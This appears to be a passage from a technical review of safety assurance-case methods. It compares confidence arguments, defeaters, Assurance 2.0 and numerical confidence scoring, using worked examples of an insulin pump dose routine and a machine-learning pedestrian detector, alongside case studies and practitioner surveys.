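Some critics accept that engineers should write down their doubts but want them in the main argument, next to the steps they concern. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, contains an example that helps to compare ways of recording doubts. The example is a small program with four blocks of code. Suppose it is the pump's dose routine. Block 1 reads the glucose sensor, block 2 calculates a dose from a normal reading, block 3 deals with a disconnected sensor, and block 4 returns the result.

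The safety claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the faulty statement runs. The evidence is a single successful test, which ran blocks 1, 2 and 4 but not block 3.

In an assured safety argument, a reader would see the claim, the test report and a black rectangle on the arrow between them. The rectangle looks the same whether the confidence argument it refers to is strong or weak, so a reader who doesn't also read that argument won't learn that block 3 is untested.

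Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives a more general reason not to separate out the confidence argument. He argues that an inductive step is a deductive step with a premise missing. For example, the step from "blocks 1, 2 and 4 have no egregious errors" to "no block has one" becomes deductive if the engineer adds "block 3 has none". Engineers who know of such a premise should put it in the main argument. If they don't know what is missing, they can't estimate how much doubt it leaves, and claims about confidence won't help them. Rushby adds that engineers can't tell when an argument has enough confidence claims, so they will be tempted to add more "just in case". Hawkins and colleagues had used the phrase "just in case" to criticise single arguments.

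He is right about known premises, and the 2011 admission rule leads to the same conclusion, because a claim about block 3 is a claim about the pump. His point about unknown premises is too strong. Suppose a company discovers that five of its last 50 hazard lists left out a hazard. It can then roughly estimate the doubt about its next list, although it can't name any missing hazard.

Other doubts concern the evidence. The test passed because the program's output matched an expected result, but someone may have calculated that result wrongly. Hawkins and colleagues would put this doubt in the confidence argument, while their critics have proposed several places for it in the main argument.

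### The SEI's confidence case

In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues still agreed that claims about the system and claims about confidence should be in separate arguments. They began from assurance claim points (ACPs), but filled each one with defeaters (reasons for doubt) and whatever eliminates them. They list eight defeaters for the ACP on the test report.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Status |
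|---|---|---|
| Block 1 contains an egregious error | The claim | Eliminated by the test |
| Block 2 contains an egregious error | The claim | Eliminated by the test |
| Block 3 contains an egregious error | The claim | Open |
| Block 4 contains an egregious error | The claim | Eliminated by the test |
| Running every block successfully might not rule out egregious errors | The inference | Eliminated by a proof from the definition |
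| The expected result was wrong | The evidence | Open |
| The test was of a different version | The evidence | Open |
| The record of which blocks ran is wrong | The evidence | Open |

Four of the eight defeaters have been eliminated, so Goodenough and colleagues score confidence in the claim as 4/8. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who proposed testing a theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. The score does not mean that the claim is 50% likely to be true, and it can't be simplified to 1/2, because that would hide how many defeaters there were.

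They prefer this to an ordinary probability because it shows better what the test achieved. If each of the four blocks has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before any testing. The test settles the question for three of the blocks but raises this probability only to 99.9%, whereas the fraction of eliminated defeaters rises from 0/4 to 3/4.

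The score depends on how engineers divide up the claim. The program has two paths, one through block 2 and one through block 3. If the engineers had argued over paths, the same test would have eliminated one of two defeaters instead of three of four, even though the same code would be left untested. Goodenough and colleagues point this out and warn against comparing scores between arguments. They also acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely than others, which a simple count ignores. The list in the table is therefore more useful than the score.

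This confidence case has 13 claims for one ACP, and the 2011 pattern for evidence has nine. The longer case uses its space better because most of its claims concern a particular doubt about this test, while the pattern's claims would be almost the same for any test.

But Goodenough and colleagues dropped a valuable part of the 2011 structure by Hawkins and colleagues, the branch in which an engineer can argue that an open doubt is small enough to accept. The top claim of their confidence case is that all the defeaters have been eliminated, whereas Hawkins and colleagues claim only that there is sufficient confidence. When evidence shows that a claim is not always true, Goodenough and colleagues give two choices: fix the system or weaken the claim, for instance by telling customers not to use the system below freezing. They note that their ideas could also fit the 2011 structure.

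### Doubts in a single argument

The SEI later gave up the separate confidence argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes an "eliminative argument", which supports claims indirectly, by eliminating doubts. Engineers write each doubt beneath the claim, inference or evidence it challenges, so anyone reading the argument sees it. For the dose routine, "unless block 3 contains an egregious error" would appear under the safety claim, and "unless the expected result was wrong" under the test report.

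At least one company has switched to this approach. BlackBerry QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, each using both GSN and a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities). For its 2018 certification, it argued by eliminating doubts instead. The company reports that reviewers could then question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and that the case seemed more honest as a result. This is the company's own impression, but it is interesting because the earlier cases had already satisfied the auditors.

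An eliminative argument is harder to use as an explanation of the pump, because readers have to work out how the pump prevents overdoses from a series of refuted failures. The untested block and the doubtful expected result also appear side by side, though the first might call for a change to the software and the second concerns only the testers' work. Engineers who split the argument in two can give a designer and an auditor the parts each needs.

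GSN's dialectic notation is a compromise. Version 3 of the standard, which made ACPs official, also lets engineers draw a claim or an item of evidence that challenges another part of the argument. If the challenge succeeds, they mark the part it defeats with a cross. For the dose routine, they would leave the ordinary argument from the test report as it was and add a claim challenging it, that the expected result was wrong.

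This keeps the main argument readable, at least while there are few challenges, but it loses the positive case for believing a step. If a step has no challenges, either somebody looked for doubts and found none, or nobody looked. The 2011 patterns require engineers to claim that they identified the deficits, and to support that claim. Engineers could add the same claim to a dialectic argument, but that would rebuild part of the confidence argument.

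Hawkins himself has become less interested in notation. In 2025 he argued that changing how people prepare safety cases would do more good than new notations and tools.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is the most thorough attempt to do without a separate confidence argument. They try to make every reasoning step deductive, so that the step itself leaves no doubt. They do this with a *side-claim*, which states the condition under which the lower claims guarantee the higher one.

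For the dose routine, the claim that the program has no egregious errors would divide into one claim for each block, with a side-claim that the program contains only these four blocks. (In the SEI's version, the possibility of an overlooked block is a defeater.) For an argument over hazards, the side-claim is that engineers have found all the hazards and considered them separately and in combination. This puts the most important doubt about the insulin pump in the main argument, where a reader can't overlook it.

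An engineer uses evidence in two steps. The engineer first claims "something measured", such as that a test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4 and gave the expected output, and then infers "something useful", such as that these blocks contain no egregious errors. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had the fewest bullet holes per square foot in their engines, so the fuselage seemed to need armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engine were not coming back, and recommended armouring the engines.

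Reviewers then assess the argument's logic before they consider any probabilities. The claim about block 3 has no evidence, so the argument fails, however strong the evidence about the other blocks is. Anyone who suspects that the expected result was wrong can attach a defeater to the test evidence. The affected claim and every claim that depends on it then count as "unsupported" until someone investigates. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the claims count as supported again, but the defeater stays on record so later reviewers can see how it was answered.

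Developers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, which they must classify by risk. A *significant* doubt can't remain. A *minor* one is tolerable alone, but many together may not be. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby remark that ten warnings from an automated code checker that people have to judge by hand might be acceptable, but not 100. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if its total risk is below the threshold for concern, and doubts are *negligible* if even a large number of them would not matter. This improves on the 2011 patterns, in which engineers argue that each deficit is acceptable by itself and so could accept 100 of them.

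Calculating probabilities is the last step and is optional. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied together their confidence in each lower claim, so five claims with 99% confidence each gave 95% for the claim above. Oddly, deleting one of the five raised the result to 96%. They replied that the deletion would leave a gap in the logic, which the earlier check would catch. In August 2025 they stopped recommending this calculation for general use, in favour of one that accounts for why the lower claims support the higher one.

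Assurance 2.0 has drawbacks too. Rushby concedes that strictly deductive steps may be very difficult to write. Adding a side-claim also leaves the original doubt in place, as a doubt about whether the side-claim is true. To support the claim that engineers have found all the hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that the engineers diligently used a well-accepted method. That they did so is a claim about the development process, and in Assurance 2.0 it can appear in the main argument among claims about the pump. Engineers can move the support for a side-claim into a separate subcase, but if they do this for every claim about process, the result will look much like an assured safety argument.

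A separate confidence argument is also easier to adjust to the level of risk. Under DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives for level A software but only 26 for level D. With two arguments, engineers could make the same claims about a less critical system and require less confidence in them. In a deductive argument, they can't simply omit a supporting claim, because the step above it would no longer hold. Rushby would let them accept weaker evidence for the same claims or reorganise the argument. He admits that this makes it harder to say what makes one sound argument stronger than another.

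### A number for every inference

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (May 2026), Herd, Kelly and colleagues proposed attaching confidence to every link in the main argument, treating each link as a warrant that can itself be doubtful. This Kelly is Jessica Kelly of the Fraunhofer institute in Munich, not Tim Kelly of York.

For each item of evidence, experts divide a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, or they can calculate these shares from data. With the usual settings, 18 successes and no failures give a belief of 18/20, or 0.9, and an uncertainty of 2/20, or 0.1. Experts then give two more opinions for each link, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one on how far to believe it if the premise is false.

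If belief in the test report on the dose routine is 0.9 and belief in the link from the report to the safety claim is 0.95, belief in the claim is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. An expert who knows that nobody ran block 3 might give the link only 0.6, which would reduce belief in the claim to 0.54. The calculation therefore keeps doubt about the report separate from doubt about what it proves, much as Hawkins and colleagues separate trustworthiness from appropriateness.

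Herd and colleagues' example is an expanded version of the 2011 argument over two hazards, with a belief of 0.95 in every link. With fairly realistic evidence, belief in the top claim is 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Perfect evidence would raise belief only to 0.86, because the links still contribute 0.14 uncertainty.

The weakness is that engineers can't tell from 0.6 that they should test block 3. Someone has to write down the reason for the number, and Herd and colleagues suggest doing so in a GSN justification, an ACP, a defeater or a small confidence argument. They treat ACPs as optional, so their method can work with or without a separate confidence argument. Engineers who kept only the numbers would lose the explanations they need to improve the pump.

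The method also requires a lot of judgement. The safety argument with 61 claims has 20 inferences and 41 links to evidence, so experts would have to supply 122 opinions about links alone. Herd and colleagues recognise that this work grows with the size of the argument. They also point out that some of their formulas assume that pieces of evidence are independent, although several measurements often come from the same data.

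### What happened when numerical methods were tested

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence. They took the inventors' own examples, changed them slightly and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the methods. The papers on the other three gave no worked example that they could reproduce and use for this purpose. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that all the methods failed, which overstates the finding.)

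One of the nine was Ayoub, Chang and colleagues' method, which also divides belief into three shares. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for each. The top claim scored 0.80 for sufficiency. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, and the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence masked the bad. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08. With another method, they reduced confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

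Herd and colleagues' newer method should avoid the masking. Where several claims must all be true and there is no uncertainty, they multiply the beliefs, so one hazard with a belief of 0.05 keeps the total at or below 0.05. But the total could still depend on how engineers group the hazards. If experts give each hazard a belief of 0.95, the total is 0.90 for two hazards and 0.36 for 20. Experts who split a hazard into ten parts would need to raise their belief in each part, and they might not think to.

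These failures support the case for a verbal confidence argument in one respect. Hawkins and colleagues would require a separate reason for accepting the bad evidence about one hazard, so strong evidence about the other 20 could not offset it in a calculation. A reader could still miss the bad evidence among 485 claims.

Another of Graydon and Holloway's examples counts as much against verbal arguments as against numerical ones. In the method of Nair and colleagues, an assessor answers four questions about a hazard log, namely whether a different person checked it, whether the team's manager is identified, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information about their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine that one engineer compiles the log and another checks it, that everyone knows both to be hopelessly incompetent, and that the records fully document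 their attendance and lack of competence. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the method rates the log's trustworthiness very high. The arithmetic does not cause this error, and an engineer who turned the four questions into claims in a confidence argument would make the same mistake.

People's verbal judgements also vary. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same conclusion again with the same premises, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Reviewers of a confidence argument make similar judgements, usually without a scale.

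Graydon and Holloway hold that anyone who proposes a numerical method has to show that it works, and that one plausible example is not enough. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system lead to similar confidence, and whether systems that inspire more confidence have fewer accidents. It is fair to hold the 2011 proposal to the same standard, since it also rests largely on worked examples. Researchers could run all of these checks on verbal confidence arguments.

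## What happened when engineers used the two-part structure

Engineers at York also published two case studies on real software in 2011, the same year as the proposal to split safety arguments in two. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) applies a set of GSN templates to a driverless vehicle and an aircraft computer. It describes the templates as "broadly in line" with the two-part structure, and the engineers planned to review them for full consistency with it, so the case studies test a structure similar to the proposed one.

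The templates follow the software's design from its overall requirements down to its code. At each stage, engineers must show that the safety requirements are right for that stage, that the design meets them, that nobody has introduced a hazardous error, and that someone has assessed how the software could fail.

### A driverless vehicle

The Wildcat is an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems adapted to drive itself along a route of GPS waypoints. If it loses the GPS signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors, and the error in this estimate grows with time. In a long tunnel, the vehicle could drift into an object that its planned route avoided.

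The researchers who built the argument had never used the templates and had little experience with safety cases. They covered only one part of one hazard, a collision after the loss of GPS, and stopped where they would normally have cited evidence. They had no test reports to defend, so the case study could not show whether a separate argument about evidence is useful.

Filling in the template did expose a gap in the requirements. One requirement was for the vehicle to "maintain last good path" until the GPS signal returned, but it didn't specify what the software could do wrong, or even whether software was responsible. The researchers had to write down the software's contribution to the hazard, which was that it might fail to plan a safe path without GPS, and the 2011 admission rule requires the same discipline.

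Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the templates are fairly easy to understand, because newcomers managed to apply them. But they also mention difficulties for people unfamiliar with the approach, and want clearer instructions for large, complex safety cases. The argument covered only part of one hazard, so it could not show how well the templates work at that scale.

### An aircraft computer

The other system was a safety-critical computer for an aircraft. Its software consisted of a Controller, which performed all the system's functions, and a Safety Monitor, which checked the Controller's critical outputs and blocked any that would violate one of a list of safety properties. Engineers had written these properties in Z, a mathematical specification language, to make their meaning exact.

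The project was at a fairly early point, and some of the evidence had only been planned. Hawkins and colleagues went through the design stages and asked what evidence would directly show that the Safety Monitor enforced the properties.

| Design stage | Evidence | What someone still had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software system | Tests against the safety properties | Nothing further about the link to the properties |
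| Modules | Tests of each module against its own specification | The Safety Monitor's specification captures the properties |
| Classes (the parts of a module) | Tests of each unit against the design | The design of the classes captures the properties |
| Source code | Automated analysis of statements that programmers add to the code for a tool to prove | These statements capture the properties completely and correctly |

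The third row was the main assurance deficit. Passing the unit tests would show only that the code matched its design, so the tests could all pass even if the design had lost one of the safety properties. The templates also showed that engineers had looked for new ways the software could fail only at the module level, and without much structure, when they needed to look at the other levels too.

These are problems of appropriateness, the harder kind to find. Better-trained testers or a stricter audit would not have revealed them, because nothing was wrong with how the engineers planned to run the tests. The case study is reasonable evidence that questioning every stage can find deficits that a review of the testing process would miss.

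The evidence that this saved money is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues say that the team might otherwise have found the deficits later, at greater cost and with possible delays. That is plausible, but they had no similar project without the templates for comparison. They also don't report how large either argument was or how many hours it took, so a manager could not use the case studies to estimate the method's cost.

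More surprisingly, the development team learned from the exercise that many of the activities it concentrated on were general assurance work that did not address any particular way the software could contribute to a hazard. In a two-part argument, such work belongs on the confidence side, and only if it supports a specific inference, context or item of evidence. A team could use this test to decide which activities to drop, although there is no report that this team dropped any.

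### A scheme for defence suppliers

BAE Systems later funded the 2012 framework for software suppliers. Hawkins and Kelly set criteria for the trustworthiness of evidence at each level of criticality, for use in the supplier's confidence argument.

| Factor | Critical | High or Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate organisation | Separate department | Separate person |
| Staff | Expert | Practitioner who needs no detailed supervision | Supervised practitioner |
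| Method | Systematic reasoning that it achieves the required outcome | Objective criteria for accepting the result | Few or no objective criteria |
| Audit | By another organisation | By another department | Self-check |
| Tools | Systematic reasoning that the tool works correctly | Evidence that the tool works correctly | Little or no evidence |

This is more practical than a blank template because a supplier can see before signing a contract that it will need an outside auditor. The criteria also require staff to be competent, not just to have records of competence. The hazard log in Graydon and Holloway's example would therefore fail, because the people who wrote it had good records but were incompetent.

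However, High and Medium share the same criteria, so they differ in the wording of their claims: High requires "all reasonably practicable steps" and Medium only "steps". An integrator would struggle to accept evidence at one level and reject it at the other.

Suppliers judge whether evidence is appropriate by consulting a list of the limitations of each type. For example, years of service may not have exposed every relevant error, and the software may have run in a different environment from the new one.

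Hawkins and Kelly believe that the framework strikes a difficult balance between guiding suppliers and constraining them, but they report no results from its use. They say that its principles have proved valid on "a number of platforms", and the published support they cite is the paper on the Wildcat and the aircraft computer. The framework is therefore evidence that a large defence company was interested enough in the idea to pay for it, but it doesn't further test whether the idea works.

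### Three theses on defence and security

Reinhardt designed a framework for Australian military aircraft that grades a system's architecture, the claims about its behaviour and the evidence for those claims. He sorts limitations in evidence into intolerable, constrained and tolerable, much as Menon and colleagues sort assurance deficits, and discusses how these limitations relate to assurance deficits.

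Reinhardt tested the framework in more ways than anyone else discussed here. Other specialists reviewed it through a workshop and a questionnaire. He compared it with real aircraft designs and the history of past projects, worked through a constructed example, and argued against his own thesis. He also used it as an audit tool and to help evaluate contracts on several projects. But he could not evaluate it on a project from start to finish, which would have shown whether suppliers could produce the required evidence on time and at an acceptable price. He concludes that the framework "could help" to avoid past problems and asks for trials on real projects.

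*Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020) describes work on British defence software, sponsored by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Some projects accept only evidence that developers followed a set process, which can rule out otherwise good technical solutions. Standish built a tool that helps decision makers combine different kinds of evidence. People judge the characteristics of each item, and the tool combines their judgements using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "this evidence is strong" to be partly true. The tool also takes cost and time into account, and searches automatically for efficient combinations of evidence.

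After trying the tool on several defence case studies, Standish concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This supports the idea that suppliers can fill gaps with other evidence, and any company that wants to apply ACARP needs a way like this to compare the cost of evidence with its value. But the equivalence depends on people's judgements about each item of evidence and on the rules for combining those judgements. Comparing the failure records of software approved in each way would be a more independent test. The public version of the thesis also omits sensitive material, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. Standish's approach attaches judgements to evidence, so it tests something closer to what Rushby wants than to a full confidence argument.

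*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) gives the confidence argument a larger role. Johnson wanted safety and security specialists to keep their own methods but exchange information at agreed "synchronisation points". A technical risk argument covers how safety and security risks affect each other. A confidence argument covers the organisations and people involved, because unclear responsibilities and poor procedures for accepting risk can undermine the technical work.

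The insulin pump's Bluetooth problem shows why this might help. Each group of engineers could assume that the other was handling attacks, and no single test report is at fault. A claim that "someone is responsible for every way an attacker could cause an overdose" would reveal the gap. That claim fits naturally in Johnson's confidence argument but less well in the 2011 version, where each confidence claim has to address a particular step.

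Johnson's case studies included an insulin pump and a comparison of the safety and security principles that British nuclear inspectors use. Johnson calls the evaluation partial and reports that the approach has "some utility" in modelling how safety and security are related and in finding organisational gaps. This modest conclusion is fair for a method that several groups would have to use together over the life of a system.

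### An autonomous ferry without a separate confidence argument

McGeorge and Glomsrud had argued that engineers could do without a special confidence argument. Their later paper, *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), describes an industrial project in which DNV worked to assure the navigation of an autonomous ferry. The team identified everyone with an interest in the ferry, assessed its operational risks and began a single assurance case, supported by computer simulations of the ferry's behaviour.

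For the ferry, the engineers used a software tool to record their confidence in each item of evidence and each step of the reasoning, and to trace that confidence up to the top claims. They recorded their judgement of each step with the step itself, whereas an assurance claim point (ACP) would have linked the step to a separate argument.

The team could not finish the single case because it would have needed too many claims, with too many complicated dependencies between them. Several companies also shared responsibility for the ferry, and they did not necessarily want to disclose all the details to one another.

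The team then divided the problem into "contracts". In each contract, a component guarantees something as long as certain assumptions are true. For example, the ferry's situational awareness system guarantees that it will supply predictions about obstacles, and its motion planning system assumes that it will receive data on all of them. Engineers could check each contract separately by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption held. They could also check each connection between components by asking whether one could keep its guarantee while another's assumption was false. This might happen if the awareness system correctly reported every obstacle it was designed to recognise but was not designed to recognise swimmers.

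An engineer who writes a confidence argument for an inference has to ask almost the same question, whether the lower claims could be true and the higher one false. The ferry team therefore did much of the analysis that a confidence argument requires without drawing one. They could also leave out the internal details of the ferry's positioning system, which already had its own assurance and a proven record, and concentrate on the new navigation functions.

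A separate confidence argument for the whole ferry would probably have had the same problem. It would have added claims to an argument that was already too large and required details about testing and staff that companies are often reluctant to share. A confidence argument for each component, written by the company that made it, might have worked better. McGeorge and Glomsrud don't report trying this, and they don't give the number of claims or the cost of either attempt.

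### How practitioners judge confidence

Case studies mostly show what a method's inventors can do with it, so Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases to find out what other engineers do. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. Sixteen had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had helped to write them. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) gives a fuller account of the interviews.

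The interviewer asked how they assessed confidence in a case. The table gives some of the methods they mentioned.

| Method | Practitioners who had used it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or others | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Systematic questioning of each reasoning step | 5 |
| Confidence arguments | 3 |
| Counting ratios, such as doubts resolved out of the total | 3 |
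| Bayesian networks | 2 or fewer |
| Assurance 2.0 | 2 or fewer |

All the participants relied on review, but one said that colleagues set a lot of store by peer review, "probably more store than I'm comfortable with". Only five described a reviewer who checks step by step whether the lower claims justify the higher one. Others may have done this without mentioning it, but a review can also consist mostly of correcting typing errors.

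Three of Diemert's 19 participants (16%) had used confidence arguments, which is the most direct evidence of how far the two-part structure has spread. Even if Diemert had chosen the participants at random, the true share among all practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%. But they came from Diemert's professional network, and 13 were in North America. Only four were in Britain, where SCSC maintains GSN and promotes the split, so the interviews may understate how common confidence arguments are there. The questions were also open-ended, so participants may have forgotten to mention a method they had once used.

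The same recruitment may partly explain the popularity of defeaters, because Diemert works with eliminative argumentation and probably knows others who do. But defeaters were far more popular than confidence arguments, and Diemert finds it interesting that they have spread faster than ACPs, although both have been in the literature for about as long. Diemert suggests that defeaters have large benefits, such as less confirmation bias, and are easy to add to existing practice. One participant said of a team's first attempt at using them: "We discovered something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously."

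The effort involved may also explain the difference. An engineer can write one defeater in a minute and stop there. The first ACP requires an argument about support, deficits and whether to accept them, and a reader may then expect the same for other steps. But practitioners who used defeaters did not know when to stop looking for more. They also disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the argument, since outsiders might see them as a sign of weakness. A separate confidence argument could record the resolved defeaters without showing them to every reader.

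Most participants (thirteen) had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and no more than two had used one on a real system. "A number with no basis in reality is worse than no number," said one. They worried that managers would believe a precise figure without reading the argument behind it, and that nobody could explain to a regulator what 86% confidence meant. Hawkins and colleagues chose in 2011 to argue in words rather than calculate, which would suit these practitioners. But Diemert points out that verbal confidence arguments have a similar problem, because someone still has to decide whether they are satisfactory.

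The most common objection to confidence assessment of any kind was the extra work, which 13 participants raised. Twelve said there was too little guidance on how to do it. Nine asked how they could be confident in the method itself. This is a practical form of the regress problem, because a company that pays for a confidence assessment wants a reason to trust the result.

Even so, 17 of the 19 participants said that confidence assessment had been good for their projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. But Diemert counted ordinary peer review as a method, so a participant who praised confidence assessment could have meant that a colleague read the safety case and found a mistake. The answers show that practitioners want someone to check their arguments, but not that they want a separate confidence argument.

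Diemert also compares the interviews with five earlier surveys of practitioners. In one, Nair and colleagues questioned 52 people and found that judging how well evidence supports a claim was an important challenge. Cheng and colleagues heard similar concerns about uncertainty from nine experts. In a third survey, done years before anyone proposed adding a second argument, engineers at Swedish car companies worried about the extra work of preparing a safety case. Diemert and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a gap remained between the methods researchers propose and what practitioners need.

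### An experiment that would compare the two structures

None of these case studies or surveys compared reviewers who read a two-part argument with reviewers who read the same material in a single argument. The case studies have no control group, and in most of them the people who developed a method also judged it. Their findings about particular systems are more reliable than their claims about benefits. For example, anyone with the aircraft computer's documents could check whether the unit tests left a safety property untested, but there is no way to check how much later the team would have noticed the gap without the templates.

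A direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could take a realistic safety case for the insulin pump and write it in two forms with the same claims and evidence. In one form, claims about testing and competence would be in a separate argument linked by ACPs. In the other, they would appear next to the steps they support. The researchers would then plant ten flaws in both:

- Three would concern the pump, such as a hazard with no safeguard.
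- Three would concern the evidence, such as a test report for the wrong software version.
- Four would be visible only to someone who connected the two, such as self-checks that serve both as the main protection against an overdose and as the reason for tolerating a doubt.

Each experienced reviewer would receive one form at random and the same amount of time. The researchers would count the flaws and false alarms each reviewer reported, and record whether the reviewer would approve the pump. They should also record which pages each reviewer opened. If half the reviewers never looked at the confidence argument, that would matter more than how well it was written.

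The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that reviewers find 50% of the flaws in a single argument and 60% in a two-part one, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63 reviewers,

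or 126 in total. That is more than six times as many people as Diemert interviewed, in a profession with few members.

Researchers would need fewer reviewers if each one assessed two systems, for example the pump in one form and a railway signal in the other, because each person would serve as their own comparison. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 across reviewers, about 32 reviewers would be enough. Half would have to start with the two-part form, to balance out any improvement with practice, and each system would have to appear equally often in both forms.

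This would test only how people read arguments, but much of the case for the split is about writing them. Engineers who separate the two kinds of claim are supposed to include less irrelevant material and notice more deficits. To test that, researchers could give several teams the same project files, with known gaps in the evidence, and ask half of them to write a two-part argument. They could then compare the hours each team spent, the length of its arguments and the number of gaps it recorded. Teams are expensive, so the study would probably have too few to detect anything but a large difference, but it would produce the figures on hours and length that the published case studies lack.

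The results might be mixed. Reviewers who read the two-part version might find more flaws in the pump, because less material surrounds the claims about it, but miss more flaws that span both arguments. A company could then keep the arguments separate and assign one reviewer to look only for dependencies between them.

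## Confidence arguments for machine-learning components

An engineer who doubts the insulin pump's dose routine can read its code, find each loop and check that it ends. Engineers can't check software that learned its task from examples this way. To build a pedestrian detector for a car, developers collect thousands of street photographs and pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until the network draws nearly the same boxes. An engineer can read these numbers but can't tell from them why the network finds one pedestrian and misses another.

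### Why the confidence argument carries more weight

Engineers can divide a claim about an ordinary program into claims about its parts, as with the four blocks of the dose routine. A neural network also has parts, but developers don't give each one a job that an engineer could state and check. The claim that the detector finds pedestrians therefore rests almost directly on a test report. Most of what engineers can add concerns the images, labels and training, which all belong in the confidence argument under the 2011 admission rule.

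The requirements are also incomplete. Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing" in their correct position. For the network, this becomes a rule that its bounding boxes may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Developers can test this rule, but it doesn't specify how close to the crossing counts as "close" or what to do about a reflection in a shop window.

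By default, the training data determine the answers to such questions, and those answers may be bad. The same guidance describes a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. This weakness was in the data, so a code review could not have found it.

A test score is evidence only about inputs like those tested, and it is hard to say which inputs are alike for a neural network. A network can classify one image correctly and fail on another that looks the same to a person.

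### The detector's test report

Suppose the safety argument claims that the detector finds at least 97% of pedestrians within 50 metres, on British town streets, in daylight, with no more than moderate rain. (The figures are invented.) The evidence is a test in which the detector found 9,830 (98.3%) of the 10,000 pedestrians labelled in a set of images. If those pedestrians were a random sample from those streets, chance alone would make the score uncertain by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the serious doubts about the claim come from other sources.

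| Doubt about the test report | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers overlooked some pedestrians | Trustworthiness | The record contains errors |
| Developers tuned the network on the test images | Trustworthiness | The test was not a fair one |
| Few people in the images have their legs hidden | Appropriateness | The images don't cover the claim |
| The labelling rules count a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist | Appropriateness | Labellers did their work correctly, but the claim means something else |
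| The score treats each image separately | Appropriateness | The car has to find a person in time, not in one image |
| The photographs come from Germany | Appropriateness | The claim is about British streets |
| The car runs a compressed version of the network | Appropriateness | The test was of a different version |

*The test set.* Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians stood behind parked cars that hid their legs, and the detector found only 40 of them. It found 98.9% of the others, so the overall score still looks excellent. On a street where parked cars hide the legs of one pedestrian in five, the detector would find

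0.8 × 98.9% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 87%.

The measured detection rate depends on the labels. If the labellers overlooked 300 people, and the detector found only 50 of those, the true rate is 9,880 out of 10,300, or 95.9%, which is below the requirement. The labellers and the detector may well miss the same people, because both see only the photograph. The labelling method matters even when experts do the labelling. The 2021 guidance cites a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists chose the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

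If a detector has a 1.7% chance of missing a pedestrian in each image, its chance of missing that pedestrian altogether could also be close to 1.7%, even if the car gets ten images before it has to brake. Ten misses in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, but a detector that misses someone because a parked car hides their legs will probably miss them in the next image too.

The images may match the real roads covered by the claim in some respects but not in others. Better weather in the German photographs would matter, but different number plates probably wouldn't. An engineer has to say which differences could affect the detector, but may not know.

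Three of these doubts might appear in the register of deficits as follows.

| Field | Overlooked pedestrians | Hidden legs | German photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | How many people the labellers missed, and how many of those the detector missed | The detection rate when an object hides the legs | Whether the score holds on British streets |
| Possible counter-evidence | Unlabelled people in a sample that a second team checks | A low score on 1,000 such pedestrians | Misses recorded during trial drives in Britain |
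| Response | Check a random sample against laser scans of the same scenes | Collect more examples, retrain, and test on new images | Collect British images; limit the car to the trial area until then |
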